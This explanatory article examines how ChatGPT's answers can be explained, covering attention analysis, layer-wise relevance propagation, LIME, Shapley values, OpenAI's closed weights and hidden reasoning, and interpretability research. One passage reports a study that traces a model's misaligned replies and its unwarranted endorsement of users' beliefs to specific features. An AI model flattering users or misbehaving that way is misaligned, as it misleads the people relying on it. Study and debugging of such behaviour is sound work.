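# Explaining ChatGPT's answers with attention analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation

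## What would count as an explanation of a ChatGPT answer?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions were good. These weights, rather than rules written by programmers, determine how the model reaches an answer, but a person cannot read them as reasons for that answer.

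Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to make systems like ChatGPT understandable to people. From 2023 on, several review articles recommended its techniques for ChatGPT. One technique, attention analysis, measures how strongly a model draws on each part of a text while processing it. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the score the model gave an answer and divides it backwards through the network until every word of the prompt has a share. Whether either technique explains an answer depends on what the person asking wants to know.

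A language model might continue the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Someone who asks why could want to know which words in the prompt made the difference, and whether "Brown bears live in the" would have led to a different answer. They could also want to know which parts of the network connected ice bears with a region, and in what order. Or they may doubt the answer and want grounds for believing it, such as an encyclopedia entry confirming that "ice bear" is another name for the polar bear and that polar bears live on and around the sea ice of the far north.

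Satisfying one of these requests doesn't necessarily satisfy another. If the model had continued with "Antarctic", an analyst might correctly show that "Ice" and "bears" drove the choice, and might even trace the whole computation, but the answer would still be false. The encyclopedia supports "Arctic" regardless of how the model arrived at it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports interviews in which participants used ChatGPT to complete three tasks with known correct answers. The interviewers asked whether participants viewed ChatGPT's responses as explanations and, separately, whether the responses described how ChatGPT had arrived at its answer. A paragraph about sea ice and seals explains where polar bears live, but it need not describe anything that happened inside the model.

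### From a prompt to the next token

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into a sequence of numbers. *Using ChatGPT for human–computer interaction research*, a primer for researchers, describes this step for the text on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Treating each word of the ice-bear prompt as one token is a harmless simplification and gives five tokens.

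The tokens then enter a transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. The transformer assigns each token a vector, meaning a long list of numbers, and carries that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes the vector at each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to the running total *h*:

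*h*′ = *h* + attention update

*h*″ = *h*′ + feed-forward update

(The formulas omit normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range.) *Exploring ChatGPT and its impact on society* (Haque and Li, 2024) lists 96 layers for ChatGPT in its GPT-3 generation, so the vector at "the" would receive 192 updates before the model produced its next token. Because the final vector is a sum, an analyst can ask how far each update pushed it towards "Arctic". This is difficult to answer because every update also depends on the ones before it.

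An attention block contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. For every text, the model computes new attention weights in each head. These weights determine how much information each position takes from itself and from each earlier position. At "the", for instance, one head might take most of its information from "bears".

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the only candidates were "Arctic", "wild" and "forest", with logits of 6, 4 and 3, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

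The software then picks one token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and each round uses the tokens produced in earlier ones. Explaining why ChatGPT gave a whole paragraph of that length therefore means explaining about 200 choices, any of which may be partly due to chance. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of applications to dementia, lists this sampling among the obstacles to transparency because identical inputs can yield different outputs.

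Even for a single token, an explanation can target either the token's logit or the gap between that logit and another token's. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The words "live in the" may well raise the logits of many places together, which would contribute to the logit of "Arctic" without making "Arctic" more likely relative to the others. The gap between the logits of "Arctic" and "wild", which is 2 in the example, is the better target for explaining why the model scored "Arctic" above "wild". Explaining the gap may rank the prompt's words differently from explaining the logit of "Arctic" alone.

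ChatGPT adds complications because it is a product rather than a single model. Haque and Li had listed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among its models by early 2024, and OpenAI has kept changing them since. The model usually receives more text than the user has just typed, such as OpenAI's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. ChatGPT can also search the web or run code before it replies, in which case a web page may explain the answer better than any word in the prompt. An explanation therefore depends on an accurate record of which model ran and what input it received.

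### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

Many of the techniques that the reviews recommend produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input token contributed to a chosen output, such as the logit of "Arctic". In an invented example for the ice-bear prompt, the scores are 2.4 for "Ice", 2.8 for "bears" and 0.8 for the other three words together, which add up to the logit of 6. These scores show which words mattered but not how the network combined "Ice" with "bears", and they are not evidence about where polar bears live.

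An explanation of this kind can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why it completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and it replies that polar bears need sea ice to hunt seals. The reply is true and relevant. But suppose ChatGPT also completes "Ice glims live in the", which names a made-up animal, with "Arctic", and completes "Bears live in the" with "forest". Then the original answer depended mostly on the word "Ice" and probably not on anything about seals, so the reply would be plausible but unfaithful to how ChatGPT produced the answer.

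A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out that a language model has no direct view of its internal computations, and that what it reports about its procedure can differ a good deal from what it did. The paper therefore treats such reports as hypotheses for people to check. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) is far more trusting. It says ChatGPT's detailed explanations offer transparency into the model's reasoning, and its only reservation is that their quality varies.

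An explanation can seem good to human readers without reflecting how the model produced its answer. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT give reasons for the facts it extracted from medical text. Human annotators approved the reasons in most cases on the majority of datasets, and the researchers concluded that the explanations were of high quality. But the annotators rated only the reasons given for correct answers, and ChatGPT also gave reasons, in a confident tone, when it was wrong. The annotators' approval measures plausibility, which is whether a reason sounds right for the text. Measuring faithfulness would require some comparison with the model's computation.

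According to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" has a formal definition in AI. Many researchers use the words interchangeably, while others distinguish between them. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the GPT models, uses explainability for a clear account of how a model arrived at an output and interpretability for an understanding of its internal processes. Fraiwan and Khasawneh (2023), in *A Review of ChatGPT Applications in Education, Marketing, Software Engineering, and Healthcare*, include both in explainability, which requires understanding how the model reached its output and being able to describe that process in terms people can follow. Here, interpretability means the study of what a model computes internally, and explainability means the aim of giving people understandable accounts of its outputs,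 though such accounts can still be wrong about the model.

### What the reviews proposed

The proposal to explain ChatGPT with existing techniques developed in general reviews of the chatbot's uses and drawbacks, which covered explainability as one topic among many. Fraiwan and Khasawneh made the fullest case for it in early 2023. They called language models black boxes and listed the problems this causes: developers struggle to find the source of an error, it is hard to hold a model accountable for consequential outputs, biases go unnoticed, and users may hesitate to trust an output if they cannot see how the model produced it.

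Fraiwan and Khasawneh suggested visualising the attention weights for each part of the input. They also suggested LIME, which fits a simple model to imitate the complex one near a single input, and a refinement of LIME that uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. They proposed counterfactual explanations as well, which describe how the output would have changed if part of the input had been different. Fraiwan and Khasawneh were more careful than most who followed. They cited work suggesting that attention may not show whether a feature pushed for or against an output, and they conceded that full transparency may be neither possible nor desirable where a model is proprietary.

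Sohail, Farhat and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding ChatGPT*, called explanation "crucial for building confidence in AI systems". They proposed feature importance scores, which are attributions, and visualisations of the most influential inputs. They also suggested models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees and linear regression, but using these would mean replacing the language model, and nobody can get ChatGPT's range of answers from a decision tree. Elsewhere in the review, they listed "inexplicability" among ChatGPT's faults and proposed that ChatGPT set out the steps of its reasoning. They therefore seem to treat attributions and self-explanations as interchangeable.

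Sohail and colleagues found little to build on in the literature they surveyed. Of the 109 papers they gathered, all published by late March 2023, 68 evaluated ChatGPT's answers or the depth of its knowledge. Researchers usually chose a topic, asked the chatbot questions and interpreted its answers. This method can show how often ChatGPT is right about medicine or law, but it doesn't examine the model's internal workings.

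Khennouche, Elmir and colleagues (2023) also included attention visualisation in *Revolutionizing Customer Interactions*, a review of 107 papers on chatbots that answer frequently asked questions. They listed it with rule-based explanations, "model introspection" and uncertainty estimates, and expected the resulting insight to promote trust in ChatGPT's outputs. Haque and Li, who called transparency and explainability essential for building trust, proposed showing users the model's attention to highlight which parts of the input influenced the output. They also mentioned confidence scores, counterfactuals, links to external knowledge and asking the model itself. A table in *Current Status of ChatGPT Use in Medical Education* similarly pairs poor interpretability with visual interfaces and XAI techniques.

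Some of these suggestions serve different requests. A link to an external source can help a reader check that polar bears live in the Arctic, but it reveals nothing about the computation. A confidence score explains neither the fact nor the computation. Haque and Li's plan for attention assumes that a large attention weight means a large influence on the answer, which is disputed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* accepts that attention maps highlight influential words, but says that they don't give causal explanations and may mislead.

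Some papers also misdescribe the architecture. Haque and Li describe GPT-3.5 as a stack of encoder layers, and Sohail and colleagues describe ChatGPT as an encoder and a decoder. The published GPT models use only the decoder design, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This affects how to read an attention map, because in "Ice bears live in the", the position of "bears" can draw on "Ice" but not the reverse.

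None of these four teams tested the proposal. They did not compute attributions for a ChatGPT answer or measure whether showing users explanations increased their trust. They also said little about whether more trust would be good, although Fraiwan and Khasawneh, Sohail and colleagues, and Haque and Li all warn in the same reviews against relying too heavily on ChatGPT. An explanation that made users more confident in both right and wrong answers would worsen that overreliance, so the reviews' argument needs evidence from experiments on trust.

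Researchers who wanted an explanation from ChatGPT itself were limited because OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models that ran the chatbot at the time. *Large language models for crowd decision making based on prompt design strategies* (2024) reports that ChatGPT gave the researchers no access for attention visualisation or LIME. They could still have used LIME, because it needs only a model's outputs, as Fraiwan and Khasawneh had noted. They instead added "Then, explain your response." to a prompt that asked ChatGPT to assess a review. ChatGPT returned a negative evaluation and a self-explanation giving its reasons.

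A later review suggests that this substitution was common. For *Explainable AI chatbots towards XAI ChatGPT*, Kovari (2025) searched Scopus in July 2024 for papers that combined chatbots with explainable AI, found 126 and kept 29. Kovari, too, links clear explanations to user trust. Yet several of the papers use ChatGPT to explain something other than itself, such as a customer segmentation, a recommended chart type or an assessment of somebody's mental health. In this literature, "explainable ChatGPT" can mean that ChatGPT does the explaining while its own workings remain obscure.

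Layer-wise relevance propagation comes from the technical literature and does not appear in the passages where the four reviews of 2023 and 2024 propose remedies. *AttnLRP* (2024), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the method to the attention layers of transformers, citing as motivation the biased predictions and hallucinations (fluent falsehoods) of large language models in general. The case for using the method on ChatGPT depends on how closely OpenAI's models resemble the transformers on which researchers have been able to try it.

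## Why have so few studies looked inside ChatGPT?

There are many studies of how ChatGPT behaves because anyone with an account can question it and check the replies. Such studies made up most of the early papers that Sohail and colleagues surveyed, but their search ended in late March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, so it can't show how long the pattern lasted.

*Large language models for crowd decision making based on prompt design strategies* is a typical example. The researchers had ChatGPT classify 474 TripAdvisor reviews of four London restaurants as positive, neutral or negative. They repeated this with scores between 0 and 1 and with a five-step scale, and ranked the restaurants by the results. An experiment like this can test whether ChatGPT judges a review as a person would, but it can't show how ChatGPT reaches its judgment, because two models with quite different internal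 computations could return the same 474 labels.

Few studies have looked inside ChatGPT, mainly because OpenAI does not give outsiders the data they would need. This data consists of the numbers the model produces between the prompt and the answer, such as its attention weights.

### What outsiders can see

OpenAI runs ChatGPT's models on its own computers and doesn't release their weights. To see a model's attention weights, an analyst has to run the model and record what each attention head computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs a backward pass, which starts from the output score and works back through every layer to the prompt. This pass uses the model's weights and the values each layer computed on the way forward, and nobody can reconstruct either from a written reply.

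OpenAI has also kept the design of its models largely secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer that learned to predict the next token and was then trained further using human feedback. It gives no further details of the architecture, including the model's size, or of the training hardware, computing power, data and methods. An analyst can't work out a backward pass through a model without knowing how many layers it has and exactly what each one calculates.

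Developers reach OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive replies, normally as text. OpenAI's reference page for the API, *Create a model response*, lists extras that developers can request, including the sources of a web search, the output of any code the model ran and an encrypted copy of its reasoning. It does not list attention weights or the vectors inside the layers.

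The list does include log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. These come close to the model's own scores. The softmax function divides every token's result by the same sum, so the sum cancels when a developer subtracts one logprob from another:

log *p*(Arctic) − log *p*(wild) = logit(Arctic) − logit(wild)

In the ice-bear example, "Arctic" and "wild" had probabilities of about 84 and 11 per cent. Their logprobs, about −0.17 and −2.17, differ by 2, which is also the gap between their logits. A developer who received both logprobs would know this gap, which most needs explaining, but not which words of the prompt produced it.

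OpenAI doesn't provide even this for its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out any request for logprobs unless they set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, according to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, so they supply no token probabilities if the same rule covers them. The rule also removes the temperature control, so researchers can't reduce the randomness in the choice of each token to make answers easier to repeat.

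Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. OpenAI's guide puts the amount at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers pay for these tokens and can see how many there were, but can't read them. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older version of the guide, shows a prompt of 75 tokens and an output of 1,186, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The visible answer could draw on all of that hidden text, so an attribution that covered only the user's 75 tokens would leave out most of the text available to the model.

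Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning instead. In OpenAI's sample response to a question about the capital of France, the summary mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but the reply is "The capital of France is Paris." Because it summarizes a self-explanation, the summary may misdescribe the hidden text, which may itself misdescribe the computation.

OpenAI chose to hide the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, when it brought the model to ChatGPT in September 2024, and announced the decision in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with the decision and took "competitive advantage" to mean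 stopping rivals from training their own models on the text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the only reason.

The concern about rivals also affects experiments. To guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, the API discards hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation if the developer switches to a different family of models. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also discards the reasoning if the developer edits anything that came before it. A researcher who changes one word of an earlier message to test its effect may therefore also change which reasoning the model can use.

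These severe restrictions rule out attention analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation, but they don't support the common claim that most explanation methods cannot be applied to ChatGPT. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations need only the replies to altered prompts, which anyone can collect. Of the techniques that Fraiwan and Khasawneh suggested in early 2023, only attention visualisation required access to the model's internals. Outsiders haven't looked inside ChatGPT because its weights are closed, but that doesn't explain why the reviews recommended the other techniques without trying them.

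### Why OpenAI keeps the weights closed

OpenAI has not always withheld its models' weights. OpenAI (2024) described this history in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was collecting views on open-weight models. In 2019 the company released GPT-2 in stages, watched for misuse, found no significant amount and then published the full weights. In 2020 it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through its API. It explained at the time that sales would help pay for its research, and that a company can respond to misuse of a model it hosts but cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

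To support the argument about misuse, the comment cites state-backed hackers who had been using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations, and whom OpenAI and Microsoft had recently found and disrupted. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledges in the comment that open weights have made academic research on the internals of models easier. It evidently accepted that closing its best models would hinder science and judged that the benefits outweighed this.

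The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also gives competition and safety as the two reasons for withholding the model's design. OpenAI said in the report that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The risk of misuse is a strong argument against publishing a model that anyone could run, but a weaker one against publishing explanations of its answers. If OpenAI computed attributions on its own servers and returned only a score for each word of the prompt, those scores would not let a hacker run the model. Commercial secrecy is probably the greater obstacle to such a service, since a company that hides its models' reasoning to hinder distillation has a motive to withhold other details too.

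### Changing models and growing inputs

A study of a hosted model also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's list of models gives shutdown dates of 23 July 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.1 and 10 August 2026 for those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the GPT-5.6 family arrived on 9 July, two weeks before the first of those dates. The reasoning guide previously recommended GPT-5.5 for most work and now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra.

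Researchers can reduce this problem by using a dated version of a model, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which doesn't change. But once OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Researchers who use an open-weight model can keep a copy and rerun the experiment later.

Even with access to the model, long inputs would be hard to analyze. At each position, an attention head computes one weight for that position and one for every earlier position, so a text of *n* tokens gives each head *n*(*n* + 1)/2 weights. The five tokens of the ice-bear prompt give 15. A text of 1,000 tokens gives about 500,000, and one of 25,000 tokens, the number OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve for reasoning and output, gives more than 312 million. Each layer has many heads, and a large model has dozens of layers. No one can read that many numbers, so an analyst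 has to choose how to condense them, and that choice can change the results.

### What OpenAI has published about its own models

OpenAI's researchers have the weights, so their work shows what remains difficult even with access. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to automate the study of neurons, the individual units of a network, each of which produces a number for every token it processes. People had previously inspected neurons by hand, which is infeasible for a model with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. The team had GPT-4 read passages of text marked with a neuron's activity and write a short description of what seemed to activate it. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on a text, and the team scored how closely the prediction matched the actual activity.

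The team applied this technique to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's scoring they covered most of what strongly activated the neuron. The vast majority scored poorly, human explanations were still better than GPT-4's, and the technique worked less well on larger models.

This work does not explain any of ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT, wrote the descriptions, but the neurons it described were in a much older and weaker model. Even a good description covers only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might prepare the model to capitalize the next word or help it count sentences.

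A year later, OpenAI turned to GPT-4 itself. For OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of recurring patterns called features. It approximates a vector *a* as

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is the fixed direction that represents one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength at the current token. The training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one token. OpenAI's autoencoder found 16 million features in GPT-4. One of them responds to phrases about things being flawed, especially people.

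OpenAI acknowledged that many features had no clear meaning and that its researchers had no good way to check the meanings they assigned. When they replaced GPT-4's vectors with the autoencoder's approximations, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features had missed much of what GPT-4 was using. A complete map might need billions or trillions of features. The features also came from a single point in the network, so they don't show how earlier layers produce them or how later layers use them.

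Of OpenAI's publications, this is the clearest case of looking inside a model that ran ChatGPT, but it lists features without explaining any answer. To explain "Arctic", someone would have to find which features were active on the ice-bear prompt and how much each one raised "Arctic" above "wild". Outsiders can't do even the first of these, because OpenAI released full autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 but for GPT-4 released only a tool for browsing the features.

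In 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried training models that would be easier to understand from the start. For OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they built models similar to GPT-2 but forced the great majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. One of their tests used Python code, in which a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The researchers found the small group of connections, or circuit, that handled this:

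1. An early layer detects that a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark, skipping the text in between, and copies its type to the final position.
3. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The circuit explains that one prediction more fully than any attribution could, because it shows the steps as well as the parts of the input that mattered. But the models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and much of their computation remains unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on this work for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still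 a challenge. It also reports preliminary results on explaining ordinary models with the same method.

The publication that comes nearest to explaining a chatbot's answer is from December 2025. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to know which features led a model to give bad replies. They could have reset each feature to its average strength and measured how much less likely the reply became, but their autoencoders typically have about two million features, and each would need its own run of the model. They estimated the effect instead:

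effect of a feature ≈ −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

*a* is the model's internal vector at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average of such vectors over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g* measures how the loss, the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, responds to small changes in *a*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 where its average is 1, and the gradient along its direction is −0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, which means that resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and cut the reply's probability to about 37 per cent of what it was. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing name layer-wise relevance propagation as one way to refine it.

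The researchers tested the method on a model that had been trained on inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and looked for the features whose effect differed most between the two. A second experiment used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It was associated with provocative, exaggerated language, and strengthening it increased bad behaviour by 53 per cent in the first experiment and unwanted endorsement by 40 per cent in the second. This is better evidence of a causal role than a high attribution alone, because the researchers intervened on the feature and had GPT-5 grade the new replies.

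Even so, Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not publish an explanation of an individual ChatGPT answer. The formula works on a single reply, and OpenAI could presumably use it on one that a user had questioned. But they averaged the results over tokens, prompts and pairs of replies to reduce noise, so their findings describe a tendency of the model. They also don't identify either model as one the public has used in ChatGPT. Their method requires gradients, which OpenAI's API does not provide.

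### Work on open-weight models

Researchers outside OpenAI can look inside models whose weights they can download, such as GPT-2. OpenAI also released its descriptions of all of GPT-2's neurons, along with the code for writing and scoring those descriptions, hoping that others would improve the method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights in the same type of network that OpenAI trained for its work on circuits. Research like this is impossible without access to the weights.

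It is therefore still true that few studies have looked inside ChatGPT itself. OpenAI has examined GPT-4 and some unnamed models, but none of the publications described here follows a single ChatGPT answer from prompt to reply, and outsiders don't have the data to do it. The claim is out of date for language models in general. Researchers now know a fair amount about the internals of models that resemble ChatGPT's, but it is uncertain how much of that knowledge applies to ChatGPT.

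## What can be learned about ChatGPT without its weights?

Two ways of explaining ChatGPT's answers require only sending prompts and reading replies. One is perturbation, which means removing or changing part of the prompt and measuring how the answer changes. This tests directly whether a word made a difference, but it takes many queries and often gives the model broken sentences. The other is to ask ChatGPT for a self-explanation, which takes a single query but may have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

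### Three ways to score the words of a review

Suppose a film review consists of the words "Never dull", and ChatGPT rates it 0.80 on a scale from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. To find out what each word contributed, an analyst also asks for ratings of the shorter versions. In this invented case, ChatGPT returns:

| Text | Rating |
|---|---|
| Never dull | 0.80 |
| Never | 0.40 |
| dull | 0.10 |
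| (no words) | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes one word at a time and uses the drop in the rating as that word's attribution. The rating falls to 0.10 without "Never", so "Never" gets 0.70. It falls to 0.40 without "dull", so "dull" gets 0.40. These attributions add up to 1.10, which is more than the original rating, because each includes the whole effect of combining the two words. Leave-one-out can also give too little attribution to words with similar meanings. In "Superb, brilliant", removing either word may change almost nothing, and both then get an attribution near zero.

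LIME removes several words at once. It creates many random versions of the text, collects the model's rating of each, and fits a simple formula to the results:

rating ≈ *b* + *w*₁ (if "Never" is present) + *w*₂ (if "dull" is present)

The fitted numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the attributions. LIME usually gives more weight to versions close to the original, but if all four versions count equally, the best fit has *b* = 0.30, *w*₁ = 0.30 and *w*₂ = 0. The formula then predicts 0.60 for the full review, although ChatGPT rated it 0.80. The prediction is too low because the formula can only add separate contributions, whereas "Never" reverses the meaning of "dull".

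Shapley values average what a word adds over all the orders in which someone could put the words in. For a text of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *f* is the model's rating of a text that contains only the words in the brackets. With two words, both sets have a weight of ½:

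*φ*(Never) = ½ (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

*φ*(dull) = ½ (0.10 − 0.50) + ½ (0.80 − 0.40) = 0

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the rating of the full text and the rating of no text, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. They match LIME's numbers in this example only because there are two words and all versions count equally. For longer texts, the two methods generally give different numbers.

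The Shapley value for "dull" is zero because the word lowers the rating by 0.40 on its own and raises it by 0.40 after "Never". Deleting "dull" from the actual review would still halve the rating. Leave-one-out measures the effect of that deletion, while the Shapley value averages it with the word's effect in a review containing only "dull". An analyst therefore has to decide which effect to measure before choosing a method.

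### Queries, chance and broken sentences

Leave-one-out needs *n* + 1 queries for a text of *n* words. Exact Shapley values need a query for every possible subset of the words, or 2ⁿ in total, which is 262,144 for an 18-word sentence, so in practice analysts estimate them from a random sample. LIME also works from a sample. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that a standard LIME program uses 5,000 altered versions of each text. They reduced this to ten per token, or 183 per sentence on average, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes.

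Sampling also makes the results vary. Two runs of LIME on the same review will usually sample different altered versions of it and return somewhat different attributions. ChatGPT's own randomness adds to this variation. Huang and colleagues removed that randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but OpenAI's newest reasoning models don't offer that control. An analyst can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If ChatGPT calls a review positive 80 per cent of the time, 100 repetitions will estimate that figure with a typical error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a typical error of nearly 6 points, so a word that shifts the result by 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Even at that precision, leave-one-out on an 18-word review would take 1,900 queries.

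Removing words can leave a broken sentence, and more queries can't solve that problem. "Never" is an odd film review, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model reads "Never dull". Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever.", and it gave 0.90. The rating fell only to 0.80 when they had removed "ever" and "greatest", and stayed there when only "One of the , movies ." remained. They suggest that ChatGPT may have filled in the missing words as if they were typing errors. If so, a small drop in the rating doesn't prove that a word was unimportant.

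An analyst can replace words instead of deleting them, which keeps the sentence natural, but the attribution then depends on the replacement. Changing "Never dull" to "Rarely dull" would make "Never" look unimportant, while changing it to "Always dull" would make "Never" look decisive. Longer answers are harder to compare because a paragraph of advice doesn't come with a rating. The analyst first has to define how to measure the difference between two replies, and other words of the prompt may look important under a different definition.

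### The 2023 test of ChatGPT's self-explanations

Huang and colleagues compared perturbation with self-explanation on ChatGPT. They took 100 random sentences from the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews labelled by people for sentiment. They asked ChatGPT to classify each sentence as positive or negative, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1. ChatGPT scored the words first in one version of the prompt and classified the sentence first in another. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 each to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 each to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else.

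The researchers also had ChatGPT list the most important words, about a fifth of the total, because people who explain a judgement rarely give decimal scores. They then computed attributions by occlusion and LIME for the same sentences and prompts. They had no access to token probabilities, so they used the confidence number in ChatGPT's reply as the model's rating.

To measure faithfulness, Huang and colleagues removed words in the order that each explanation ranked them. If an explanation is faithful, removing its top words should lower the rating a lot, and keeping only those words should preserve most of it. Removing the top word should often reverse the verdict, and it should take few removals to reverse it. The results were:

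| Prompt and method | Drop after removing top words (higher is better) | Drop when keeping only top words (lower is better) | Verdict reverses without the top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before reversal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| Scores first: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |
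| Verdict first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| Verdict first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Verdict first: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |

No method was clearly best, and the short lists of important words did no better overall. Removing the top-ranked word reversed the answer most often when occlusion did the ranking, but occlusion has a built-in advantage on this test because it ranks words by the effect of removing them. A fifth test compared each method's ranking of the words with the effect of removing them one by one, and every method scored close to zero.

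From these results, Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations perform about as well as LIME and could replace it while using less computation. But the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, and it is hard to see how such different explanations could all be faithful. The researchers suggest the methods may score similarly because the tests are not sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or because all three methods are mediocre and a much better explanation may exist.

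There is good evidence that the tests were insensitive. Removing a single word left ChatGPT's rating unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words when it scored the words first, and for 54.5 per cent when it gave the verdict first, partly because ChatGPT tends to give round numbers, such as 0.8 or 0.9, which hide small changes. For comparison, removing the top word reversed the verdict of RoBERTa, an older language model, about 25 per cent of the time in earlier work. Log probabilities, where OpenAI's API supplies them, would now give finer ratings.

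The self-explanations also look more like imitations of human judgement than measurements. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it scored the words first, and 5.69 when it gave the verdict first. When the researchers supplied worked examples with less rounded scores, ChatGPT copied some of them, such as the 0.825 for "great", into its explanation of a new review. In a review that praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", it gave "conflicted" −0.5 with one prompt and 0.8 with the other.

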